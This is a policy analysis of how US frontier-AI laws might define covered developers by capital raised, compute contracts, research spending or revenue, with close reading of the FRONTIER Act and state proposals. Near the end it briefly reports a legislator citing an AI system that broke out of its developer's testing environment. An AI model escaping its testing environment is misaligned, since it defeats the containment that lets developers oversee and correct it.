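Reflection's two computing contracts are worth more than $7.3 billion over their full terms. The lab is known to have raised $2 billion. 杨's *SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议*, a Chinese-language report from June 2026, says the lab was negotiating for another $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion. Reflection's known funding therefore cannot pay for both contracts, and the lab will need new investors or large sales to keep them going.

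Thinking Machines Lab has a wider gap between its compute plans and its funding. In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, with the first deployment "targeted" for early 2027. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt could power about 500,000 GB300-class chips, which would cost $13 billion to $22 billion a year to rent. That is two to three times the $7 billion the lab would have raised in total if it completes the round it is now seeking, counting its 2025 round but not Nvidia's undisclosed stake. A large customer would get a discount, but the plan still depends on money that the lab has not announced.

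The lab's agreement with Google is firmer, but its value is less clear. Google Cloud (2026) announced a signed contract for GB300 capacity without giving its value, and SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) relays an anonymous estimate in the "single-digit billions", which could mean $1 billion or $9 billion. The Crusoe contract has an exact price of $65 million, but it pays for running finished models, including some from other developers, according to ServerNews' Russian-language report *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026).

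SSI has disclosed the least. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) reports that Google sold the lab TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that SSI relied mainly on them until Nvidia invested. SSI's joint announcement with Nvidia does not give the starting point for the promised tenfold increase, so outsiders cannot convert it into a number of chips.

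### How much of the money reaches a training run

A well-funded lab probably spends most of its budget on computing. Reflection's contract with SpaceX costs $1.8 billion a year. If Reflection has tripled its staff since October 2025, to 180 people who cost $2 million each a year, its payroll would be $360 million, a sixth of the combined bill.

But most of the computing doesn't go into the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimated the share that does for three developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed what they spent on computing for research and development when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations each company's released models took to train, converted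 that number into dollars and compared it with the disclosed spending. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate.

| Developer | Research computing over a year | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

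The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. These shares are rough estimates. One video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's training bill. Without that model, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. Z.ai's spending figure leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower.

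These shares imply that research computing costs four to ten times as much as the final runs. The multiplier of five used earlier for a frontier project is near the bottom of that range, so some of the smaller labs may be further from a frontier model than the earlier estimate suggested.

The figures also suggest where a capital threshold might go. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion, 80 percent of it on research computing. If final runs take between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of the computing, they get

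$1 billion × 0.8 × 0.096 ≈ $77 million, or

$1 billion × 0.8 × 0.226 ≈ $181 million.

A lab with $1 billion can probably just reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations if it spends nearly all of its budget for final training runs on one model. A lab with $200 million probably can't, unless it skips most of the preliminary experiments.

### How well does computing predict capability?

Capability rises with training compute. In 2023, Toner and Fist called the correlation strong for any given type of model. A 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compares Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the length of task that each model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long people need for the same task. Ten times more compute goes with tasks about five times as long, so a step from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would take a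 model from one-hour tasks to five-hour ones. But the models with the most compute were generally also the newest, so better training methods probably explain part of the gain.

In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) calls training compute a "workable proxy" but argues that officials should also be able to cover a model based on its capabilities.

A model can do better if it works longer on each answer, and running a finished model adds nothing to the operations that the American laws count. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on a test of graduate-level science questions. To reach a score of 70 percent, models trained with about 10^25 operations used 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as many operations used 1.6 million, about 14 times more. Ruiloba Portilla gives the trade-off as 1.4 orders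 of magnitude, or about 25 times, which does not quite match those token counts, but both figures are within the range of 10 to 100 that other researchers had estimated.

Few customers would want to pay 14 times as much for an answer. A lab without customers might, for its own research.

Running a model for longer can't fully replace training. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training did better at every budget. The advantage of more training also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained at least as much on an easier test of using software tools. Helping to make a weapon is presumably more like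 the harder task, so training compute should remain a useful indicator of the abilities that matter most for catastrophic risk.

Reinforcement learning weakens the link between spending and operation count, and the link between operation count and capability. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at a much lower share of their peak speed in this stage than in the main training run, so a dollar spent on it buys fewer operations. If a lab moves money from main training to reinforcement learning, its model may improve while its operation count falls.

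Distillation lets a lab copy part of what a competitor has already paid to develop. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had drawn more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. They reason that a follower should need fewer experiments than a leader because it already knows what works. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits that reasoning, but Z.ai's lower share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

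A lab can also use its own model to write training data for the next one, by letting the model work at length and keeping the best answers. This gets cheaper as the cost of running models falls. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a broad set of tests has dropped by a median of about 73-fold a year, though the estimates vary widely. He found that the conditions for such a cycle exist, but found no direct evidence of how far labs have taken it.

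All these methods let a lab do more with less training compute, so a threshold on money or chips will miss a growing number of capable labs as the methods improve. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in 2025 that rules built on scale would have this problem, and that many more companies might produce frontier models. Large training runs are also becoming more common. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If training keeps getting cheaper, some of those models will come from companies that never raised $1 billion.

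### Writing "capital raised" into a law

The phrase "capital raised" can give very different figures for the same lab, depending on whether it includes promised investment and debt. Larkspur had raised $5 billion by the end of its second year. Suppose that in its third year, investors commit another $6 billion, with $2 billion paid at once and the rest due when the lab meets certain research goals. Larkspur also borrows $1 billion to buy chips.

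| What the law counts | Larkspur's figure |
|---|---|
| Share money received in the past year | $2 billion |
| Share money received since the start | $7 billion |
| Share money and loans received since the start | $8 billion |
| Share money announced since the start | $11 billion |

A $10 billion threshold would cover Larkspur only if the law counted announced money. Announcements are a poor basis for a legal duty, because investors can withhold later payments and a lab can raise a whole round without announcing it, as SSI apparently did. Money already received is more certain, and the company's accountants can confirm it.

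Choosing between a yearly figure and a running total is harder. A yearly figure would exclude a lab that raised $5 billion two years ago and still has most of it. A running total helps to keep a lab covered for as long as it has a dangerous model, but it would also cover a company that spent its billions years ago on something else. Legislators could count money received in the past five years, which would cover the entire history of SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection.

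Debt should count, since a lab can rent chips with borrowed money too. If the law left it out, a lab could stay below the threshold by selling notes that turn into shares later. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count payment in kind, such as computing time that a chipmaker gives a lab in exchange for shares. Sales of existing shares should not count, because the money goes to the seller, such as an early employee, and not to the lab.

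American regulators already collect some of this information. Companies that sell shares privately usually rely on Regulation D, a set of exemptions from registering the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They must file a short public notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the date of that sale, the type of security, the amount on offer, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. An official could use these notices to find a billion-dollar round without asking the lab.

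Form D doesn't include a company's valuation, and it doesn't have to name investors unless they also have a role such as director. It has a box for the company's revenue range, but the top range starts at $100 million and a company can decline to answer, so the form can't show whether a lab has passed the $500 million revenue threshold.

Form D filings are also incomplete. If a round closes in stages, the first notice may show only the first payment. The company updates it after a year if the sale is continuing, but doesn't have to file a final total when the sale ends. Some companies use a different exemption and file no Form D, and sales to foreign investors can fall outside the system. Bank loans and chip leases normally don't appear either. A regulator can use Form D to decide which companies to ask about their funding, but the form can't serve as the legal measure by itself.

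### The companies these tests get wrong

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get their money from Alphabet and Meta and hold no funding rounds of their own. A test based on capital raised would therefore miss both, although they are among the best-funded developers in the world. A revenue test covers them easily, so a law that uses a capital test should also keep a revenue test and cover developers that meet either one.

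A test based on capital raised would also cover companies that have nothing to do with frontier models. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, raised more than $1.8 billion in one round in 2021. Xaira Therapeutics, which uses AI to design medicines, started in 2024 with more than $1 billion. Bezos's Prometheus has raised $12 billion for engineering AI, several times the known total for Reflection.

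A test on compute commitments would exclude the fusion company, which has no reason to rent 50,000 AI chips. It would also cover some companies with a rich parent. Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $30 billion for computing through mid-2029, according to 杨. But the test would have to count owned capacity as well as purchases and rentals, or it would miss a developer that already owns its chips. SpaceX, which now runs xAI's business, was training Grok 5 in 2026 at Colossus II, the same data centre where it rents chips to Reflection.

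Large buyers of computing are not always frontier developers, either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025. Cloud companies such as Nebius buy chips to rent them out, and other companies run finished models for their own customers. Tallyhouse, the invented expense-software firm, could sign a contract as large as Reflection's without training anything. Because the same chips can both train and run models, a contract's size alone won't distinguish the two companies.

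A lab could also spread its computing over several suppliers, as Reflection and Thinking Machines already do for ordinary business reasons. Toner and Fist draw a warning from banking, where customers split large payments into sums below $10,000 to avoid the reports banks must file on anything above that. If a law applied to single contracts above $1 billion, a lab could sign three for $900 million each, so the law would have to count a lab's contracts together.

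### Early warning, and the objection that ambition is not capability

Capital raised gives more warning than any test that waits for sales or a finished model. Reflection announced its $2 billion round in October 2025 and its compute contract with SpaceX eight months later. An office that noticed the funding could have used those eight months to find out what the lab planned to train and how it would protect the weights. The contract itself gave hardly any warning, because Reflection got access to the chips immediately and, at full capacity, could have passed 10^26 operations within about a month. Nvidia's agreement with Thinking Machines came at least nine months before the planned deployment, but it was a plan without a price, so it was less certain to happen.

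Capital raised is an earlier sign of a frontier lab than a computing contract, but a less specific one. The earlier sign is useful for safety because some safety work has to be done before the model exists. For example, a lab needs security against theft in place before it has weights to protect.

The argument against acting on either signal is that many ambitious labs will never build a dangerous model. Inflection lost most of its team to Microsoft before it caught up with the leading labs. Thinking Machines Lab's main training run for Inkling used far less compute than the American threshold, and the lab itself wrote that the model was not the strongest available. SSI has not shown anything publicly.

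New labs with unusual methods are especially hard to judge. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes a London company, led by David Silver, that wants to build "superlearners" through reinforcement learning instead of language models. Silver led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The deal shows that the company will have modern chips, but not whether its idea works. If it does work, past links between computing and capability may be a poor guide to how capable its systems are, because those links come from a different kind of model.

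How much this objection matters depends on what companies would have to do once they crossed the threshold. Making a lab hire an outside auditor every year because it had raised $1 billion would be wasteful, since the auditor would have little to inspect until the lab had trained a frontier model. But if the lab only had to file the kind of short notice suggested earlier for a valuation threshold, covering the wrong company would do little harm. Toner and Fist discuss a similar choice between a narrow definition that officials can widen and a "broad net" from which companies can exempt themselves. A capital threshold works better as the broad net, because the fusion company could exempt itself by replying that it trains no general-purpose models.

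Legislators could also use capital as an alternative to revenue in the definition of a large frontier developer. A lab would get the heavier duties if it had begun a training run above 10^26 operations and had either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in capital. This would answer most of the objection about ambition, because starting such a run takes resources and skill. The fusion company would not be covered and would have nothing to file, and Larkspur would count as large on the first day of its run instead of in January 2030. But officials would get no early warning, because the duties would begin only with the run. To get both benefits, a law would need to require the short notice when a lab raises the money and impose the heavier duties when it starts training.

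Even the combined rule would miss a capable lab that never raised much capital. At MiniMax's spending rate of $141 million a year, $1 billion would cover seven years of research computing. Lowering the capital threshold would bring in more such labs. It would also bring in more companies that train nothing dangerous, but the compute test would still spare them the heavier duties. A lower capital threshold would not help with a lab that uses distillation or better methods to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Only a test of the model's abilities, such as the one Sexton proposes, could bring that lab under the law.

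## Would a test based on research spending work better?

A spending test measures what a lab spends on AI, while capital raised shows only what it could spend. Such a test would cover a lab with no customers, as well as Google and Meta, which pay for their AI research out of their own profits. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 count research or training costs in some form. Under most of them, a lab such as Safe Superintelligence (SSI) could take on the full set of duties without ever making a sale. The exception is a bill in Congress that also requires revenue.

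### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for a spending test in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Research counts if it trains models on large, varied datasets and has the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching or surpassing ordinary human thinking across many kinds of problem. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they suggest that legislators could instead count only spending on computing.

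Larkspur, the hypothetical lab, spent $1.2 billion in 2026, its second year. If it planned that budget before the year began, and at least $1 billion of it was for research, the law would apply from January 2026. That is 14 months before its frontier training run starts and four years before it becomes a large developer under the state revenue tests.

The sample wording has no compute threshold, because Ball and Ramakrishnan think that operations are becoming too hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include the computing that a lab uses to write synthetic training data, or the operations lost when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. Counting is even harder for a model that keeps learning after its release, as people expect SSI's to do. If every operation it performs for customers counts as training, heavy use could push even a modest model past any threshold. States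 might answer these questions differently, and a lab could choose the answers that kept it below the threshold.

A budget is easier for outsiders to understand. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies were at the frontier in 2025. They expect that group to change more slowly than its models, which would let legislators with no training in AI keep the threshold up to date. A high threshold would also spare startups and let a small regulator concentrate on a few companies.

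They reject the more direct approach of covering any model with dangerous abilities, at least for now. Under such a law, a developer that never checked whether its model could help make a weapon might never learn that the law applied to it. Dangerous abilities also tend to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A spending test avoids this problem because a lab has to know its budget anyway.

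Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that AI labs are more like banks than drug makers. What a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes the pill more dangerous, so American law regulates medicines product by product. But bad management can quickly make a bank's safe product risky, so the law regulates the bank itself. Similarly, an AI lab might have one model that acts very capably on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has some. Each might pass a safety test, but the two could be dangerous together.

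Two objections to a spending test concern Ball and Ramakrishnan. The first is that a lab could divide its research among several companies, each below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry this small. The second is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a test for the biggest spenders will miss many of the developers that matter. They reply less convincingly that the biggest spenders would still need rules of their own, and on regulating everyone else they admit that "we do not have any very good answer."

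The test would miss some pre-revenue labs. By the earlier estimate, building a model at the American compute threshold costs roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion in all. A lab that spent $700 million on one over two years, or $350 million a year, would stay well below $1 billion a year. The test also offers less protection than it seems to against a lab that finds a way to build powerful models with little computing. It would apply regardless of the lab's operation count, but only if the lab still spent heavily on something else.

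### The difference between "and" and "or"

Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention mixed tests, which combine compute with spending, as a possible intermediate step. Most later drafts used mixed tests.

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Representative Cusack of Braintree proposed the same revenue-or-spending test in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, but with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations for developers that spend at least $100 million in a year on training AI models, with no revenue test.

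Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill counts a developer as "large" if it has trained or begun training a frontier model, had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months, and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft that measured size by revenue alone.

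| Proposal | Compute | Size test for the main duties | Period | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | Over $1 billion on AI research | Last calendar year, or planned for this one | Think-tank proposal |
| Great American AI Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Last calendar year | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue **or** over $1 billion on AI research | One year | Company proposal |
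| Massachusetts amendment | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in AI revenue **or** over $1 billion on AI research | Last calendar year | Adoption unconfirmed |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue **and** at least $1 billion on AI development | Last 36 months | In committee in September, the latest record |
| ARI | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million on training | Past year | Advocacy proposal |

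A lab with no revenue can count as large under a test that requires high revenue or high spending, but not under one that requires both, however much it spends. The FRONTIER Act also has a "very large" tier, for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same 36 months. A lab with no revenue that had spent $30 billion in that time would be neither large nor very large.

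Although the FRONTIER Act joins its tests with "and", it is not always narrower than the Massachusetts amendment, because its revenue threshold is much lower and its spending test uses a three-year total. The next table compares the two for four imaginary labs. Each lab has trained a frontier model, gets all its revenue from AI and has had the same revenue and spending every year for three years.

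| Revenue per year | AI development spending per year | Large under the FRONTIER Act? | Large under the Massachusetts amendment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | No | Yes |
| $20 million | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $20 million | $400 million | Yes | No |
| $600 million | $300 million | No | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act covers the third lab, which has modest sales and a budget totaling $1.2 billion over three years. A one-year threshold of $1 billion would not cover it. But the bill exempts the first lab, which spends 25 times as much as the third.

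The spending half of the bill's test is useful because it exempts the supermarket chain with $40 billion in sales and a small AI team, even if that team starts a frontier training run, as long as the company keeps its AI spending below $1 billion. The revenue half makes a difference only for developers that have already started training a frontier model and spent $1 billion on AI. It exempts those with almost no sales, which in practice means pre-revenue frontier labs and perhaps a research institute funded by grants.

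Of the six tests, ARI's would cover the most labs that have just begun a frontier run. At the training costs estimated earlier, almost any lab that passes the compute threshold will also pass ARI's $100 million threshold in the year of the run. ARI's test resembles the compute-cost test that New York dropped from its law, although ARI counts all of a developer's training costs and New York counted the cost of the model.

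Anthropic's framework also reaches further than the state laws because its compute threshold is ten times lower. Inkling, the Thinking Machines model, probably just exceeds that threshold, so the lab would probably be covered if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's lobbyist could have emphasized this spending test more when he told WIRED in July that no startup was likely to meet the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold. The company had already proposed it as an alternative that a startup could meet.

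But the framework's penalties have the same flaw as the EU's fines. Anthropic wants them to "scale with global annual revenue", so a lab that came under the rules because of its spending might face little or no fine for breaking them. Penalties that scaled with spending would fit the test better.

Two trade groups opposed an earlier version of the Massachusetts proposal in July 2026 for a different reason. In a letter from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), they objected to the audits, arguing that there is no established profession of AI auditors and no agreed standard for them to apply. They did not discuss how the bill measures size. They also warned of burdens on small businesses and startups, which is hard to reconcile with their own description of the bill, under which only large frontier developers need an auditor.

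### From the June draft to the July bill

The July bill treats pre-revenue labs more strictly than the draft it came from. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a law firm's summary, the June draft had one tier for "frontier developers" with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year and another for "large" ones with more than $500 million. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft also gives the $500 million figure. The state laws have no revenue test for the lower tier, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the June draft, then, SSI could have trained a frontier model without becoming a "frontier developer", and would not have had to report even the theft of its model.

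The July bill removed the revenue threshold from the lower tier, so every company that has begun a frontier run has some duties. In the upper tier, it replaced the revenue threshold of $500 million in one year with $50 million over 36 months, which averages less than $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the old figure. It also added the $1 billion spending threshold.

This would make a real difference to a lab whose sales are growing, but a lab that sells nothing would never reach the threshold. Larkspur earned $4 million in 2026, and in the earlier example its revenue grows tenfold every year. By the end of 2027 it has taken in $44 million in total. If growth is smooth, it takes in about $9 million more in January 2028. Because the bill's test applies on the first of every month, Larkspur becomes large on 1 February 2028. Under the state laws, it would not become large until January 2030.

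Such a lab would still have more to do than under the state laws. Every frontier developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, and incidents include the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, even if nobody gets hurt. The bill would also allow fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, for any frontier developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules. That is a serious sum for Larkspur, which spends about $3.3 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's work on a model, including its internal use, if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

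The revenue floor would exempt the lab from the duties that let officials see what is happening before an incident. Only large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor each year, and report on risks from internal use, normally every three months. They would also have to register and, if privately held, name anyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. For SSI, the ownership requirement could have settled how much of the lab Nvidia owns.

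The bill does not define "gross revenues", so it is uncertain which labs would be exempt. If the phrase includes interest, a lab with an average of about $420 million in the bank, earning 4 percent, would take in $50 million over three years. Larkspur's $3.5 billion would earn that much in less than five months. Interest hardly matters under a $500 million threshold, but it could bring in nearly every lab that the $50 million floor would otherwise exempt. A regulator who wanted to cover SSI could argue that interest counts, but SSI would have a good reply, that few people would call the interest on investors' money a sign of commercial success.

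The other gap is in the bill's definition of "affiliate", which covers a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". The state laws count direct control too. Read literally, the federal wording would ignore the revenue of a parent company that owned a lab directly, so a pre-revenue lab could stay exempt even after a large technology company bought it. A court might refuse to read the definition that way, but the sponsors could fix the wording with a few words.

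### Why the sponsors kept a revenue floor

The sponsors describe the bill mainly as a spending test. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) calls the upper tiers "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", although both also require revenue. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin praises the bill for linking coverage to large research investments and leaving startups alone. Neither document explains why a developer that has made those investments must also have $50 million in revenue.

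The wish to protect startups does not explain the floor well. A company that has spent $1 billion and begun a frontier run may be young, but a few reports would not ruin it. The floor may be left over from the June draft, which used the same $50 million figure for its lower tier. Or the sponsors may have wanted to leave pure research alone until someone starts to sell the results. That reason is coherent but hard to reconcile with the duty to report on internal use, which exists because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

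Another sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, mentioned in the press release an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". The bill would require even a lab without revenue to report a loss of control, but would not require it to publish a plan for preventing one.

States could not fill the gap if the bill passed. According to Trahan's office, the bill is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, and would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. If California's Department of Technology recommended adding a spending test to SB 53, the legislature might no longer be able to add one.

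Federal officials could not fill this gap either, because the bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide "whether an increase is warranted". In setting the thresholds, the Under Secretary is supposed to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and to take account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. But greater efficiency is a reason to lower the thresholds, because it lets a lab build a dangerous model with less money and compute. Raising the revenue threshold would only exempt more labs.

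The one-way rule protects companies from an official who wants to extend the law to small firms, and it prevents the thresholds from covering more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But it can also leave out developers the law should cover. Anthropic would instead have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and ARI would have the regulator adjust the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by their abilities.

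The bill may never reach that point. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, and had taken no further action by early September. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. ArentFox Schiff reported in June that many observers doubted the earlier draft would get out of committee, because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. The sponsors could reintroduce the bill in 2027, with or without the revenue floor.

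### OpenAI, Google and tests of ability

OpenAI and Google also published federal proposals in June 2026, but neither is known to have suggested a spending threshold. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI urges Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and calls for annual audits of "large frontier developers" without giving a figure. In July, OpenAI's head of global affairs again praised the three state laws as a step towards a common baseline (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). If Congress also copied the definitions in those laws, it would adopt their $500 million revenue test.

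One part of OpenAI's plan might cover a lab without sales. Developers above certain "capability thresholds" would undergo regular outside assessments of their internal models and their progress towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI leaves those thresholds for others to define. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the audits and tests could act as a "tollbooth" for a startup entering the frontier tier, depending on where the threshold is set and who pays. A lab with billions from investors could afford them more easily than most.

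Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes separate rules for frontier models and for everyday uses of AI. According to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*, an industry-funded body under federal supervision would set safety standards, develop tests of what frontier models can do and receive confidential reports from yearly audits. That summary includes no size test. Walker (2026) describes the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's announcement of the paper. If they are, the definition of a covered developer matters less, because a lab that prefers to work in private could decline to be audited.

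A Senate bill from Mark Warner would give the government access to covered frontier models for testing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the bill defines those models by their abilities rather than by a fixed amount of compute. In principle, this suits SSI's case better than any financial measure, because a powerful model would count even if its developer were small, spent little and published nothing. But someone would have to discover the model's abilities first, and at a lab that publishes nothing, only the staff could do that. Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning about labs that choose not to look applies fully here.

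### What a spending test would discourage

A test based on research spending gives labs a reason to do less research. Governments usually try to encourage research, for instance with tax credits, because new knowledge benefits more people than those who pay for it. This objection is strongest against a test on spending alone, since a lab could come under the law by spending $1 billion on methods that never produced a dangerous model. The objection is weaker if the law also has a compute threshold, because then a lab has no duties until it starts a very large training run, however much it spends on research.

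A more awkward problem is that spending on safety can push a lab over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on "security, or evaluation" towards its $1 billion. Suppose a lab has $60 million in sales and $990 million in AI development spending over three years. Hiring a security team for $20 million would make it a large developer. If compliance costs $3 million a year, as in the earlier example, it would add 15 percent to the team's first-year cost.

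The incentive to stay below a spending threshold is unlikely to change many decisions, because a growing lab does not stay near the threshold for long. Larkspur's budget quadrupled between its first and second years. At that rate, a lab's spending rises from $950 million to $1 billion in about two weeks. The incentive matters more for a lab with a flat budget, which could stay just below the threshold for years. Legislators could leave safety spending out of the total, but labs would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work. Safety work and ordinary research also overlap, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

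A spending test also favours labs that build dangerous models cheaply. Suppose two labs train equally capable models, each using more than 10^26 operations. One spends $1.3 billion in a year, including $200 million on testing and guarding its model. The other spends $800 million because it copies a competitor's methods and skips most of the tests. A $1 billion threshold covers the first lab and exempts the second, even though officials should worry more about the second.

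Lowering the threshold would reduce this error, and it would do little harm in a law with a compute test, because that test already exempts nearly every firm that needs protection. The better argument for a $1 billion threshold is that the heaviest duties would strain a small staff. ARI accepts that burden at $100 million, but a law could also limit the audit to firms that spend more.

A lab could escape even a low spending threshold if it stopped training models. ARI's test measures spending over the past year, and the Massachusetts amendment measures it over the previous calendar year. If Larkspur finished its frontier model in 2027, ran out of money and stopped training, both tests would stop covering it within about two years, even if the weights were still on its servers. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window would only delay this. A spending test therefore needs the same rule as a valuation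 test, which is that a covered lab stays covered for as long as it keeps a frontier model.

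## Can a regulator measure spending and compute at a private company?

A regulator can measure both well enough to classify most labs, as long as the law specifies what to count and requires someone to report it. Spending is easiest to measure at a lab that sells nothing, because almost all of its spending goes toward developing AI. The difficult cases are computing a lab gets below the market price, projects it shares with another company, and training runs it doesn't report.

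### Why legislators like revenue

Accountants have long-standing rules for measuring revenue, and auditors can check reported revenue against invoices, bank records and tax returns. Customers keep their own records of the same sales. A lab has a reason not to understate its revenue, since its investors want to see sales grow.

Even revenue can be disputed. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a lab's models through a cloud company's online store, and the cloud company keeps a fifth. The lab records either $600 million or $480 million, depending on which company counts as the seller. The state laws' $500 million threshold lies between the two figures. But accounting standards cover this question, and a regulator can ask the auditor how the lab answered it.

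AI spending has no such standard. Company accounts often give a total for research and development, but that total can include research unrelated to AI and usually spreads the cost of chips over several years.

### Which spending counts?

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts "paid or incurred" that are "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. The definition applies regardless of how the company treats those amounts in its accounts or tax returns.

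Researchers' salaries and training data fit this definition easily. So do failed training runs, because the definition doesn't require the work to produce a model. It is less clear whether pay in shares counts. If 50 researchers each earn $500,000 a year in cash and $1.5 million in shares, three years of pay comes to $75 million without the shares and $300 million with them.

The words "attributable to" leave open how a company should divide costs that serve several purposes. Suppose a lab spends $2.1 billion on computing over three years. Its researchers use 40 percent of the chip-hours, its customers use 40 percent, and the remaining 20 percent are idle. If the lab counts only the hours its researchers used, its research spending is $840 million. If it also counts half the idle hours, the total is $1.05 billion, which exceeds the bill's $1 billion spending threshold.

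SSI avoids most of this difficulty because it has no customers using its chips. Regulators could take an AI lab's total spending from its audited accounts and presume that all of it is AI spending unless the lab shows otherwise. That presumption would make no sense for Google or Meta, but a revenue test already covers them.

### What is a free chip worth?

The bill appears to count the full price of a chip when the lab buys it. If a lab bought $900 million of chips in January 2027, all $900 million would count at once. Accounts that spread the cost evenly over five years would show $540 million by the end of 2029. This stops a lab from lowering its total under the bill by assuming its chips will last longer. But the purchase drops out of the 36-month window in February 2030, even if the lab is still training models on those chips.

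Discounts and payment in kind make spending harder to measure. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 28 million chip-hours on GB300s, by the earlier estimate. The table uses an assumed market price of $4 per chip-hour.

| How the lab gets the chips | Cash paid | Value at the market price |
|---|---|---|
| Rents them at the market price | $112 million | $112 million |
| Uses cloud credits bought at a 75 percent discount | $28 million | $112 million |
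| Gives the supplier shares in the lab | Nothing | $112 million |

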